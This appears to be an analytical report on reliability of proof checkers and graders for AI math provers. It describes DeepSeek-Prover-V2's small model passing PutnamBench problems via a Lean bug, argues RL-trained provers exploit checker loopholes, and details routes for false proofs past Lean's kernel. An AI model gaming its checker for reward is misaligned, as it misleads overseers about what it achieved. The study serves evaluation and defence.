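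A harness can also record a correct proof as failed when the checker was too busy to check it. With 48 GB of memory, Ren and Li's service accepted 27 simultaneous sessions and refused the 28th, with a message explaining why and when to try again. A harness that gives zero reward for any reply other than success would count that refusal as a failed proof.

There is some evidence that verdicts rarely vary when limits are generous. AXLE, Kimina Lean Server and a fresh copy of Lean gave the same verdict on each of the 5,000 proofs. Milikic and colleagues ran 2,004 programs from their benchmark a second time, and only four verdicts differed from the stored ones. The second run used the same version of Lean but different software around it, so those four differences may not be random. Neither comparison can reveal that a correct proof was rejected if every run rejected it.

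### A test with no false rejections

Ren and Li's service shows that an interactive checker can accept a much larger share of known-correct proofs than lean-gym did. They split a large Isabelle library, HOL-Analysis, into 11,984 blocks, each containing a definition, a theorem with its proof or something similar, and submitted them in order. The service accepted every block. Each one ran after the earlier parts of its file and with that file's imports, so short names kept their original meaning.

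They also tested whether the service could reject faulty proofs. They damaged the proofs of 200 theorems in three ways: replacing the proof with `sorry`, removing its last step, and changing the name of a cited fact to one that doesn't exist. The test also included the undamaged versions and complete files. All 890 of the service's verdicts matched those of Isabelle's standard build command, which checks whole files from scratch.

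These results come from a single library that Isabelle's standard tools can build in six minutes on the same machine, so none of its proofs can be very slow. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often a time limit would cut off a correct proof written by a model.

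## When does a checker accept something that is not a proof?

A test with deliberately damaged proofs, like Ren and Li's, covers only the faults its designers think of. In 2025 the AI company DeepSeek reported solving at least three benchmark problems with proofs that Lean had never checked because of a bug nobody had thought to test for. Lean's front end, which includes the elaborator, gave no sign that the proofs were incomplete. The error did not come from the kernel, which never received the proofs.

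### How DeepSeek's false proofs passed

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two provers, a large one with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. The large model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, for a combined total of 62. Ren and colleagues present this as a skill that the small model discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, and an appendix gives two examples.

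On 1 May 2025 Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's online discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) that both printed proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. One of the problems concerns an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the grid contains an a-by-b block made up only of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. The core of the model's proof looks like this:

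```lean
a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
_ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
_ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
```

The first and last lines convert a number into a cardinal and back, which changes nothing. The middle line is the whole theorem, and the proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

People use `apply?` while writing a proof to search Mathlib for results that might help. If no result finishes the goal, the tactic prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why it gave no warning in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used:

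1. Lean has a special "synthetic" `sorry` for places where it has already reported an error. It hides later error messages that contain one, so that a single mistake doesn't produce a string of complaints. The tactic `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without reporting any error first.
2. The detour through cardinals caused a real error. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the proof now mentioned a universe level that did not appear in the theorem's statement. The message about this contained the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hid it.
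3. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reached the stage at which it warns about `sorry` and sends the proof to the kernel.

Lean reported no error or warning, but there was no theorem. A harness that relies on Lean's messages records this as a success. Huajian Xin, one of Ren's co-authors, wrote that the previous DeepSeek prover's harness relied on those messages and that the new one should use the same method.

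Several ordinary checks missed the fault. Zhu found that the code editor showed no problem and that Lean's build command succeeded. Even lean4checker, which sends stored proofs through the kernel again, reported nothing, probably because there was no stored theorem to recheck. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed the fault, but only because it gives an error when it can't find the theorem. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called the fault a bad user-interface bug and argued that any automated pipeline should confirm afterwards that the supposedly proved theorem exists.

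The fault that DeepSeek's proofs relied on was present up to Lean 4.12.0. Version 4.13.0 removed it by moving the check on universe levels to a later stage. Zhu knew of no earlier report of the problem. Zhu then found a related case that still worked in then-current versions, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention only the 4.20.0 fix.

### What happened to the scores

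The fault barely changed the large model's results. DeepSeek had released 439 miniF2F solutions, and only one used `apply?`. That solution was for a validation problem, so the test score of 88.9% did not change. Participants in Jiang's discussion ran the released solutions through stricter checks, and this was the only one that failed for a reason other than running out of memory. DeepSeek later removed the file and reduced its validation count by one, which would lower the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6%.

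The PutnamBench count fell from 49 to 47 for a different reason. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, checked all 49 of the large model's proofs with SafeVerify, and all passed. But two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made the problems much easier than intended. After Tsoukalas sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the official result became 47 of 657.

The small model's results are much less certain. In a revised version of the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Nobody seems to have published a recount of the 13 extra solutions, but the original scores give some reason to suspect that many of them were false. The small model can either reason at length before writing a proof or write the proof directly. Reasoning raised its best score from 75.0% to 82.0% on miniF2F, and from 24.7%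 to 29.6% on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems. On PutnamBench, however, it solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 11 with it. If all 13 extra solutions were false and the others sound, the score without reasoning would drop to 10, which is lower than the score with reasoning, as on the other two benchmarks.

One of the three solutions, the second printed Putnam proof, is hard to confirm because Zhu could not get it to run. Its indentation was wrong, perhaps from a copying error, which stopped it from running, but it seems to use the same combination of cardinals and `apply?`.

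### Other ways around the kernel

A proof can also pass because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets a file declare any statement as an axiom, which a later proof can cite. Benchmark designers can accidentally allow this by writing a problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then makes the theorem available for other code in the file to cite as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available. Their automated search found 199 unsound uses of axioms or `sorry` in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its provers, and none in the four other benchmarks they examined.

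Some tactics require trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. To prove a statement such as "this large number is prime", Lean can do the calculation inside the kernel, which is slow, or compile it to machine code and run it. The tactic `native_decide` does the second and records the answer as an axiom. The proof is then only as reliable as the compiler and any faster substitutes that a library supplies for its own functions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known bugs in these parts have led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement can be proved.

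Whether accepting such a proof is a mistake depends on the benchmark's rules. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled calculations inside well-tested tactics as generally trustworthy, but a harness that permits only the three standard axioms will reject any proof that uses them. SafeVerify, for example, rejects a `native_decide` proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has created a separate axiom for each compiled calculation, so a reader can see which results a proof assumes.

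Code can also alter Lean's record of checked results. Lean 4 lets users write programs that run while Lean processes a file, and many tactics are such programs. They run in the same process as the kernel. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a few lines of code could add a false theorem to the record without sending it to the kernel. Lean treated everything in the record as already checked by the kernel, and `#print axioms` listed no axioms for proofs that used the false theorem.

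Lean's developers were not surprised. Mario Carneiro had known about the possibility for some time and did not consider it a soundness bug, because the code avoids the check and does not affect the logic itself. Others in the discussion found it worrying that Lean gave users such direct access. By the next day there was a prototype tool that sent every recorded theorem through the kernel again and caught the false one.

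A related trick changes the meaning of the statement. One participant in Jiang's discussion wrote a file that redefined the name for the square root to mean a function that returns its input unchanged, and then proved that √2 = 2. The proof was valid under that definition. Another participant ran SafeVerify on the file, and it detected the change.

### Faults in the kernel

All of these routes work even if the kernel is perfect. Kernels can also have errors, and people reported several in 2026. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that both Lean and SafeVerify accepted.

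Two more faults became known within a week in July. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this fault, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, was not affected.

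The second fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, but it relied on an error in how the kernel handled certain recursively defined data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

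This fault could also get a false proof past comparator. An advisory on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) adds that the Collatz file reported no axioms and passed nanoda, a second kernel that another developer wrote independently in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the same error, but Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) explain that a single proof can exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated.

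In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers argue that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This argument is convincing for accidental errors, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. It is less convincing if a person or a search process can keep adjusting a proof until every kernel accepts it.

A fault outside the kernel can have the same visible effect. In September the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue ticks that normally indicate a checked theorem. The cause was a fault in a low-level function for extracting part of a string (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The company found the fault, which affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

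### Are these cases rare?

The record is fairly reassuring for someone who uses a prover's published scores. One of 439 released miniF2F solutions was false, and Tsoukalas checked 49 PutnamBench proofs and found none that were false. None of the kernel faults described above is known to have raised a benchmark score. Most required specially written code, which a harness can forbid, and Lean's developers fixed the worst one on the day it was reported.

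However, a fix in Lean doesn't help a harness that still uses an old version. DeepSeek's harness accepted false proofs because it ran Lean 4.9.0, although 4.13.0 had already removed the fault. Upgrading would have removed one false acceptance, but DeepSeek would also have had to repair dozens of valid proofs. When one participant in Jiang's discussion ran the released miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because Mathlib's maintainers had renamed results.

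The low rate is less reassuring when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. A reply in Rute's discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) argued that any model trained this way will use a fault once it comes across one, because doing so earns the same reward as a correct proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues likewise write that such provers will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

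A fault can escape a test and still matter in training. If one attempt in 100,000 triggers a false acceptance, a test with 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of finding none. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each of 256 problems in every training step, or 8,192 attempts. At that rate, the model would trigger the fault about eight times in 100 steps. If the other 31 attempts at the same problem failed, GRPO would give the false proof an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2. Training would then make similar proofs more likely, so false acceptances would become more common.

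Faulty proofs can enter the training data in other ways. Ren and colleagues also used expert iteration and collected most of their validation solutions during training. The false miniF2F solution is in a category whose solutions were all collected this way. If the released file is the proof they collected, the model probably trained on it.

But the evidence does not show that a prover will find *every* fault. The large model left 27 miniF2F test problems unsolved after 8,192 attempts at each. It could have passed many of them if it had routinely combined `apply?` with a universe error. Rute was surprised that the model had not used the trick more often, and another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough. The two DeepSeek models shared much of their training data and went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, yet only the small one used the cardinal trick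 frequently.

A false-acceptance rate measured before training is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the risk. How far the rate rises depends on how often the model finds the fault by chance, how easily it can exploit the fault on other problems, and how long training continues. NanoProof's false proofs in the Lean REPL are a second example of a prover finding a gap without being directed to it. The 2026 kernel faults show that newer models can help people find much subtler errors when asked to look for them, but not that a prover has found one on its own during training.

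### Search or intent?

The DeepSeek case shows that a large enough search can find a fault that the checker's developers did not know about. This can happen even without training. A model that tries each PutnamBench problem 1,024 times makes more than 660,000 attempts in total, and a single false acceptance is enough to count a problem as solved.

People in Jiang's discussion disagreed about whether the model had exploited the bug in any stronger sense. Auguste Poiroux suggested that the model might have learned to use `apply?` to flood the output with suggestions and so hide earlier errors, but Lean had suppressed the errors for a different reason. Zhu at first thought that two unrelated bugs had coincided. After seeing that the small model introduced cardinals for no mathematical reason, and that this triggered the fault, Zhu concluded that the model had discovered and exploited it.

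The cardinal detour is good evidence that training favoured the trick, but not that the model represented the proofs as false or meant to deceive anyone. A false proof that the checker accepts receives the same reward of 1 as a correct one, and human authors use `apply?` legitimately. The small model used the trick when writing proofs directly, without written reasoning that might show what it was doing. Nobody reported testing whether it would stop if Lean began to report the error.

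*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the more distant worry that training a model against checkers and monitors it can defeat might make it very good at fooling people. DeepSeek's false proofs would not have fooled many people, since a reader spotted the problem within about a day by looking at two of them.

Intent may matter less than it seems in deciding how strict a checker should be. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead or exploit bugs. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group, regardless of intent.

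## What if the statement given to the checker is wrong?

A prover's score can be misleading even if the checker never makes a mistake, because a person or a model may have mistranslated the problem into Lean. Some mistranslations make a problem impossible, and others let a prover pass without solving the original problem.

### Problems that become impossible

Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 4 − 24 is 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example about a quantity P = t² − 12t + 180, where t is a day from 1 to 6. The problem is to find the day on which P equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version makes t a natural number:

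```lean
theorem u_math_684 (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
  let P := t^2 - 12*t + 180
  P = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

The last line states that P is 160 if and only if t is 2. But in Lean t² − 12t is 0 on all six days, so P is always 180. The theorem is false for t = 2, so no prover can prove it.

A missing assumption can have the same effect. One exercise in ProofNet, the benchmark of textbook problems, asks for a proof that a subspace U of a space V is all of V if and only if the zero vector is the only vector orthogonal to everything in U. *Herald* (2024), which describes a collection of Lean statements paired with ordinary-language versions, lists this among ProofNet's inaccuracies. The claim holds if V is finite-dimensional, but it can fail otherwise. It fails, for example, when V consists of the infinite sequences whose squared entries have a finite sum, and U consists of those with only finitely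 many non-zero entries. Only the zero sequence is orthogonal to everything in U, yet U is not all of V.

It can be hard to tell whether a missing assumption matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use this exercise as an example of a *correct* translation in the instructions for their AI auditor. They also say that another ProofNet exercise is false without the assumption of finite dimension, but it is true in every vector space. That exercise asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the kernel of a linear map and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the kernel works, and every subspace has a complement.

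### Problems that become too easy

Another ProofNet exercise is to show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. A standard proof shows that there can be only one Sylow subgroup with 13 elements, which makes it normal. In the Lean version, p doesn't have to be prime or divide 312, so a prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup then contains only the identity element, and that subgroup is normal in every group.

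Contradictory assumptions make a problem even easier, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. In Rute's online discussion *ProverBench* (2025), Thomas Zhu described a miniF2F problem that assumes the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5. The translator wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean treated 1/4 as natural-number division, which gives 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the assumption became 1 = 1/5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derived a contradiction from it and passed. Another prover, Kimina-Prover, did not find this shortcut and failed, so the difference in their scores on this problem did not reflect their ability to solve the intended one.

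### What an automated audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faulty statements in 13 released variants of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench, FormalMath and CombiBench. The variants have 10,318 entries in total. FormalMath has 5,560 problems ranging from school competitions to undergraduate mathematics, and CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems.

Most of their programs search for risky expressions. For example, when one finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that b is no larger than a, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs search for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. The programs issued 4,833 warnings in total, and the team counts 398 of these as defects with a machine-checked certificate.

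Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are overlapping versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same formal statements, so the same 74 warnings are counted twice. A single problem can also cause several warnings; ProverBench has 370 warnings for 325 problems.

Many warnings also don't point to real errors. The team checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were about expressions that the statement's assumptions already made safe. Even an unprotected expression can be harmless. In one miniF2F problem, the task is to solve an equation with nested fractions, and the Lean version doesn't rule out denominators of zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, which adds some cases to check, but none of them gives a new solution. The statement is therefore still true, just harder to prove than intended. A participant in Rute's discussion discovered this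 when DeepSeek's model failed to prove it.

Half of the 398 certified defects are the axioms and unfinished proofs in ProverBench. Some of these ruin the problem, but others may not. For example, one exercise describes a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the Lean file declares as an axiom that *every* such function has this value. The function that is always zero contradicts the axiom, and a participant used this to prove `False` in one line. Zhu pointed out that other axioms seem to state an earlier part of the same exercise. That is bad practice, but it doesn't by itself make the later part false or trivial.

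The programs also miss errors that leave a statement true and its assumptions consistent. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a lemma that assumes one subspace has a smaller dimension than another. The Lean function for dimension returned 0 for any infinite-dimensional space, so the assumption failed whenever the larger space was infinite-dimensional. The formal lemma was true but omitted a case that the original covered. A test for contradictory assumptions would not have found this error, because the assumptions can hold for finite-dimensional spaces.

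### What human reviewers found

Human review gives something closer to an error rate. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8%) in the Lean 4 version of ProofNet. They went through the benchmark three times, each time reading every statement, searching for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and running a prover to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw they had missed. They released the corrected benchmark as ProofNet#.

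In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts compare formal statements with the original text. The experts found errors of meaning in 38.5% of ProofNet's statements and 16.4% of miniF2F's.

These rates depend on how strict the reviewers are. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 150 statements that the *ReForm* experts had accepted. They required a formal statement to restate the text, apart from differences that a reader can resolve at a glance. Only 94 met this standard. Another 36 were equivalent to the text, but showing this took a further argument. Of the rest, 12 relied on a reading or assumption not in the text, and eight were not equivalent to it.

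One of those eight concerns two permutations, σ and τ, that cancel each other out and never move the same element. The translator instead wrote that each element is moved by exactly one of them. If only one of them moves an element, applying both still moves it, so the two can't cancel out. The assumptions contradict each other, yet experts had labelled the statement correct.

AI reviewers can also miss contradictions. In a case described in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a model translated a formal statement back into ordinary language, and the result was judged faithful to the source. A later review of the proof found that two of the assumptions contradicted each other. The project then added a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on what the conclusion says, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

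### What correction does to a score

To test the effect of impossible problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

The zeros were inevitable because the original statements were unprovable. The results after correction show that at least some failures came from the benchmark and not from the prover, but they don't show much more. The 20 problems were not a random sample, since the team picked problems that its programs had already shown to be defective. Even in a random sample of 20, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 38%. The two provers differed by a single problem, which is almost no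 evidence about which is better.

On ProofNet, by contrast, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on the corrected statements in ProofNet#. They attribute the drop to the repair of weakened statements, but don't give the figures.

### What rose from 40% to 70% on miniF2F

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's formal statements, including 16 that were unprovable, and also corrected the ordinary-language versions. It reports that the best accuracy of a full pipeline rose from 40% on the original benchmark to 70% on the corrected version, miniF2F-v2.

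In this pipeline, one model has up to 128 attempts to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and human experts judge whether the translation is faithful. A second model then has 32 attempts to prove the Lean statement. The team compares the proved theorem with the original competition problem and gives no credit if the theorem oversimplifies it. The 70% is therefore the share of problems for which translation, proof and final comparison all succeeded, not the pass rate of a prover given a correct Lean statement.

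The 40% and the 70% also match the results of different provers. On the test problems, Ospanov and colleagues report an increase from 49.2% to 69.7% for Goedel-V2 and from 40.2% to 60.2% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, both with the same translation model, so each prover gained about 20 percentage points. These figures are for the easier of two corrected versions, which gives the answer in some problems where the competition asked contestants to find it. On the version that restores the competition format, Goedel-V2 reached 61.5%.

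The pipeline also did not prove more theorems after the correction. Goedel-V2's result fell from 77.5% to 74.2% if we count every proof that Lean accepted, including proofs of excessively simplified problems. The stricter result rose only because far fewer of the proved theorems were simplified versions of the competition problem, which narrowed the gap between the two results from 28.3 points to 4.5.

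For one translation model, an automated judge accepted the translations of 97.5% of the original test problems, but Lean experts accepted only 62.7%. A fully automatic version of this pipeline would have counted many proofs of the wrong theorem as successes.

### Why errors can cancel in the total

Ospanov and colleagues also gave the formal statements directly to five provers, as most published evaluations do. All five scored lower on the corrected benchmark. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 73.4% to 68.1% on the test problems, but its results moved in both directions:

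| Problems in the original benchmark | Number | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| Total | 98 | 73 | 61 |

The model's result changed on at least 22 problems. It gained five and lost at least 17, so the fall of 12 in the total understates how much easier the simplified problems had been.

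With other numbers, the two kinds of error could cancel out. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 problems, and translation errors have made ten of them impossible and 20 too easy. A model that could prove half of the correct versions loses five successes on the impossible problems. If it proves 15 of the easy versions where it would have proved ten of the correct ones, it gains five. Its total is the same as it would have been on a benchmark without errors, but ten of its individual results are wrong. Those results would mislead anyone who used them to see which kinds of problem are difficult for the model.

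Whether the errors cancel also depends on the model. A stronger model that could prove 90% of the correct versions would lose nine successes on the impossible problems. It could gain at most two on the easy ones, since it would have solved 18 of those 20 anyway. Its score would be at least seven points too low, so the benchmark would understate its lead over the weaker model.

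## How often do graders of written proofs, final answers and code misjudge?

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, so evaluators often use a language model to grade proofs in ordinary language. In comparisons against expert marks that give both error rates, single models from 2025 and early 2026 rejected 5% to 39% of correct proofs and accepted 5% to 28% of faulty ones. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Test suites for code accept many wrong programs and can also reject valid ones.

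### How far experts agree

Graders of written proofs are checked against expert judgement, which can also be wrong. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people with experience of olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two of them independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If their mistakes were unrelated, each expert was wrong about 5% of the time. In most disagreements, one of the two had overlooked an error, so the experts probably marked too many proofs as correct.

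Graders agree less closely on finer scales. Olympiad graders give each solution 0 to 7 points. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had more than one expert mark 41% of the solutions in the ProofBench dataset, and the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that graders marking research-level problems from 0 to 3 gave exactly the same mark in only 56.2% of comparisons.

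Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as graders on 292 of their proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of them, and on 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority verdict was used. They conclude that the best models grade about as well as people. Because some of the labels are wrong, 89.3% slightly understates GPT-5's accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', GPT-5 misjudged about 6% of the proofs. The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is doubtful, because for most of the project the experts could read a model's summary of possible problems before giving their verdict.

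Accuracy alone can also make a poor grader look better than it is. A program that rejected every proof in this test would have been right 64% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

### Both error rates for written proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert marks. Google's internal models had written the proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave several models each problem, a reference solution and the proof to be graded. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and by that standard the experts had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. Grayzel repeated the test on ProofBench, whose 435 proofs come from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The experts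 had passed 94 of those. The error rates below follow from the scores that Grayzel reports:

| Proofs | Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Faulty proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench, all 1,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.8% | 9.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| | Pass only if all three agree | 22.3% | 6.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench, sample of 200 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.0% | 17.5% |
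| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| ProofBench, all 435 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.4% | 4.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 14.9% | 8.2% |
| | Pass only if all three agree | 41.5% | 2.1% |

The expensive models did not clearly beat the cheap ones, although Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 100 times as much per proof as GPT-OSS-120B. But the sample was small, and the 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 is four proofs out of 57.

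A grader's error rates also depend heavily on the proofs. The share of correct proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected was twice as large on ProofBench as on IMO-GradingBench, while the share of faulty proofs that Gemma-4-31B accepted was less than a third as large. Gemma's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was the lowest of the three cheap models on one dataset and the highest on the other. A published error rate could therefore be badly wrong for new proofs.

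Many of the mistakes concern borderline proofs. In 32 of the 45 cases where all three cheap models passed a proof that the experts had failed, the expert mark was 4 or 5. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give either 1 or 6 to a proof that was mostly right but had a gap. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 grade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap models on 18. Its decisions often depended on conventions, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

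Averages hide most of these mistakes. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it reference solutions and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average marks had a correlation with the experts' of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Each average covers 30 problems, so errors on single proofs partly cancel. When models sorted single proofs into four categories without a reference solution, the best model, o3, was right only 54.0% of the time. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, since the categories are roughly equal in size.

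### Strict and lenient instructions

The same model can be too lenient or too strict depending on its instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of olympiad proofs. The models had no reference solutions, and on the first two sets only a full 7 points counted as correct. (Naik and colleagues call the acceptance of a flawed proof a false negative, which is the reverse of the usage here.)

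Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average of the two error rates was therefore between about 12% and 23%. The smaller models were worse mainly because they accepted more faulty proofs. Their false-acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the false-rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

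One of the three sets of instructions told models to check every step strictly. It brought false acceptances close to zero for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

Sometimes the grader approved a faulty proof because it repeated the flawed reasoning. In other cases it supplied a missing argument and then treated the proof as complete. One remedy was to tell the grader to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair needed real changes. No single instruction caught every error, so the study combined eight different ones in 12 runs and accepted a proof if at least eight runs approved it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

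When a grader checks a solution step by step, one rejected step is enough to fail the whole solution. The grader therefore has several chances to catch a wrong solution, but also several chances to fail a correct one by mistake. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 accepted 21.3% of wrong steps but only 6.3% of wrong solutions, and it rejected 5.7% of correct steps but 14.3% of correct solutions.

A small test on research mathematics had a similar outcome. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a strict grader that caught all ten faulty proofs but passed only eight of the 11 correct ones. One of the three correct proofs it rejected divides by certain entries of a matrix. The stated assumptions allow these entries to be zero, but the human expert assumed they were positive, as is usual in that field. Ten faulty proofs are too few to show that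 such a grader rarely accepts errors, since one that accepted a quarter of faulty proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Two systems try to limit false rejections by checking the errors the grader reports. The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) rejects a solution only if a separate check confirms one of the reported errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a grader together with a second check that filters out false reports of errors.

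### What a marking scheme adds

Graders that see only the problem and the proof give marks that are too high. Ma and colleagues tested six models this way on ProofBench, and each model's marks averaged between 0.9 and 2.6 points above the experts' on the 7-point scale. With a reference solution and a marking scheme for the specific problem, o3's average excess fell from 0.92 points to almost zero and GPT-5's from 1.03 to 0.30, but GPT-4o's was still 1.8.

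Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. A reference solution alone reduced GPT-5's excess only to 0.80 points and hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's. Similarly, Dekoninck and colleagues found that adding the reference solution changed the accuracy of correct-or-incorrect verdicts by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. However, the experts who marked ProofBench used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Some of the closer agreement may therefore come from applying the same rules rather than understanding the proofs better.

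### Are graders equally strict with every model?

A grader that is too lenient can still rank models correctly if it is equally lenient with all of them. The evidence on whether graders are this consistent is mixed. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or clearly favoured some models over others. Grayzel's good results for GPT-OSS-120B don't contradict this, since they measure overall agreement and the grader had a reference solution. In Grayzel's own data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on ProofBench was lower than the experts' by 2.8 percentage points for proofs from DeepSeek-R1 and 6.9 points for proofs from o3. The difference between these gaps is enough to reorder two models with similar scores, although the sample is too small to show that the grader favours a related model.

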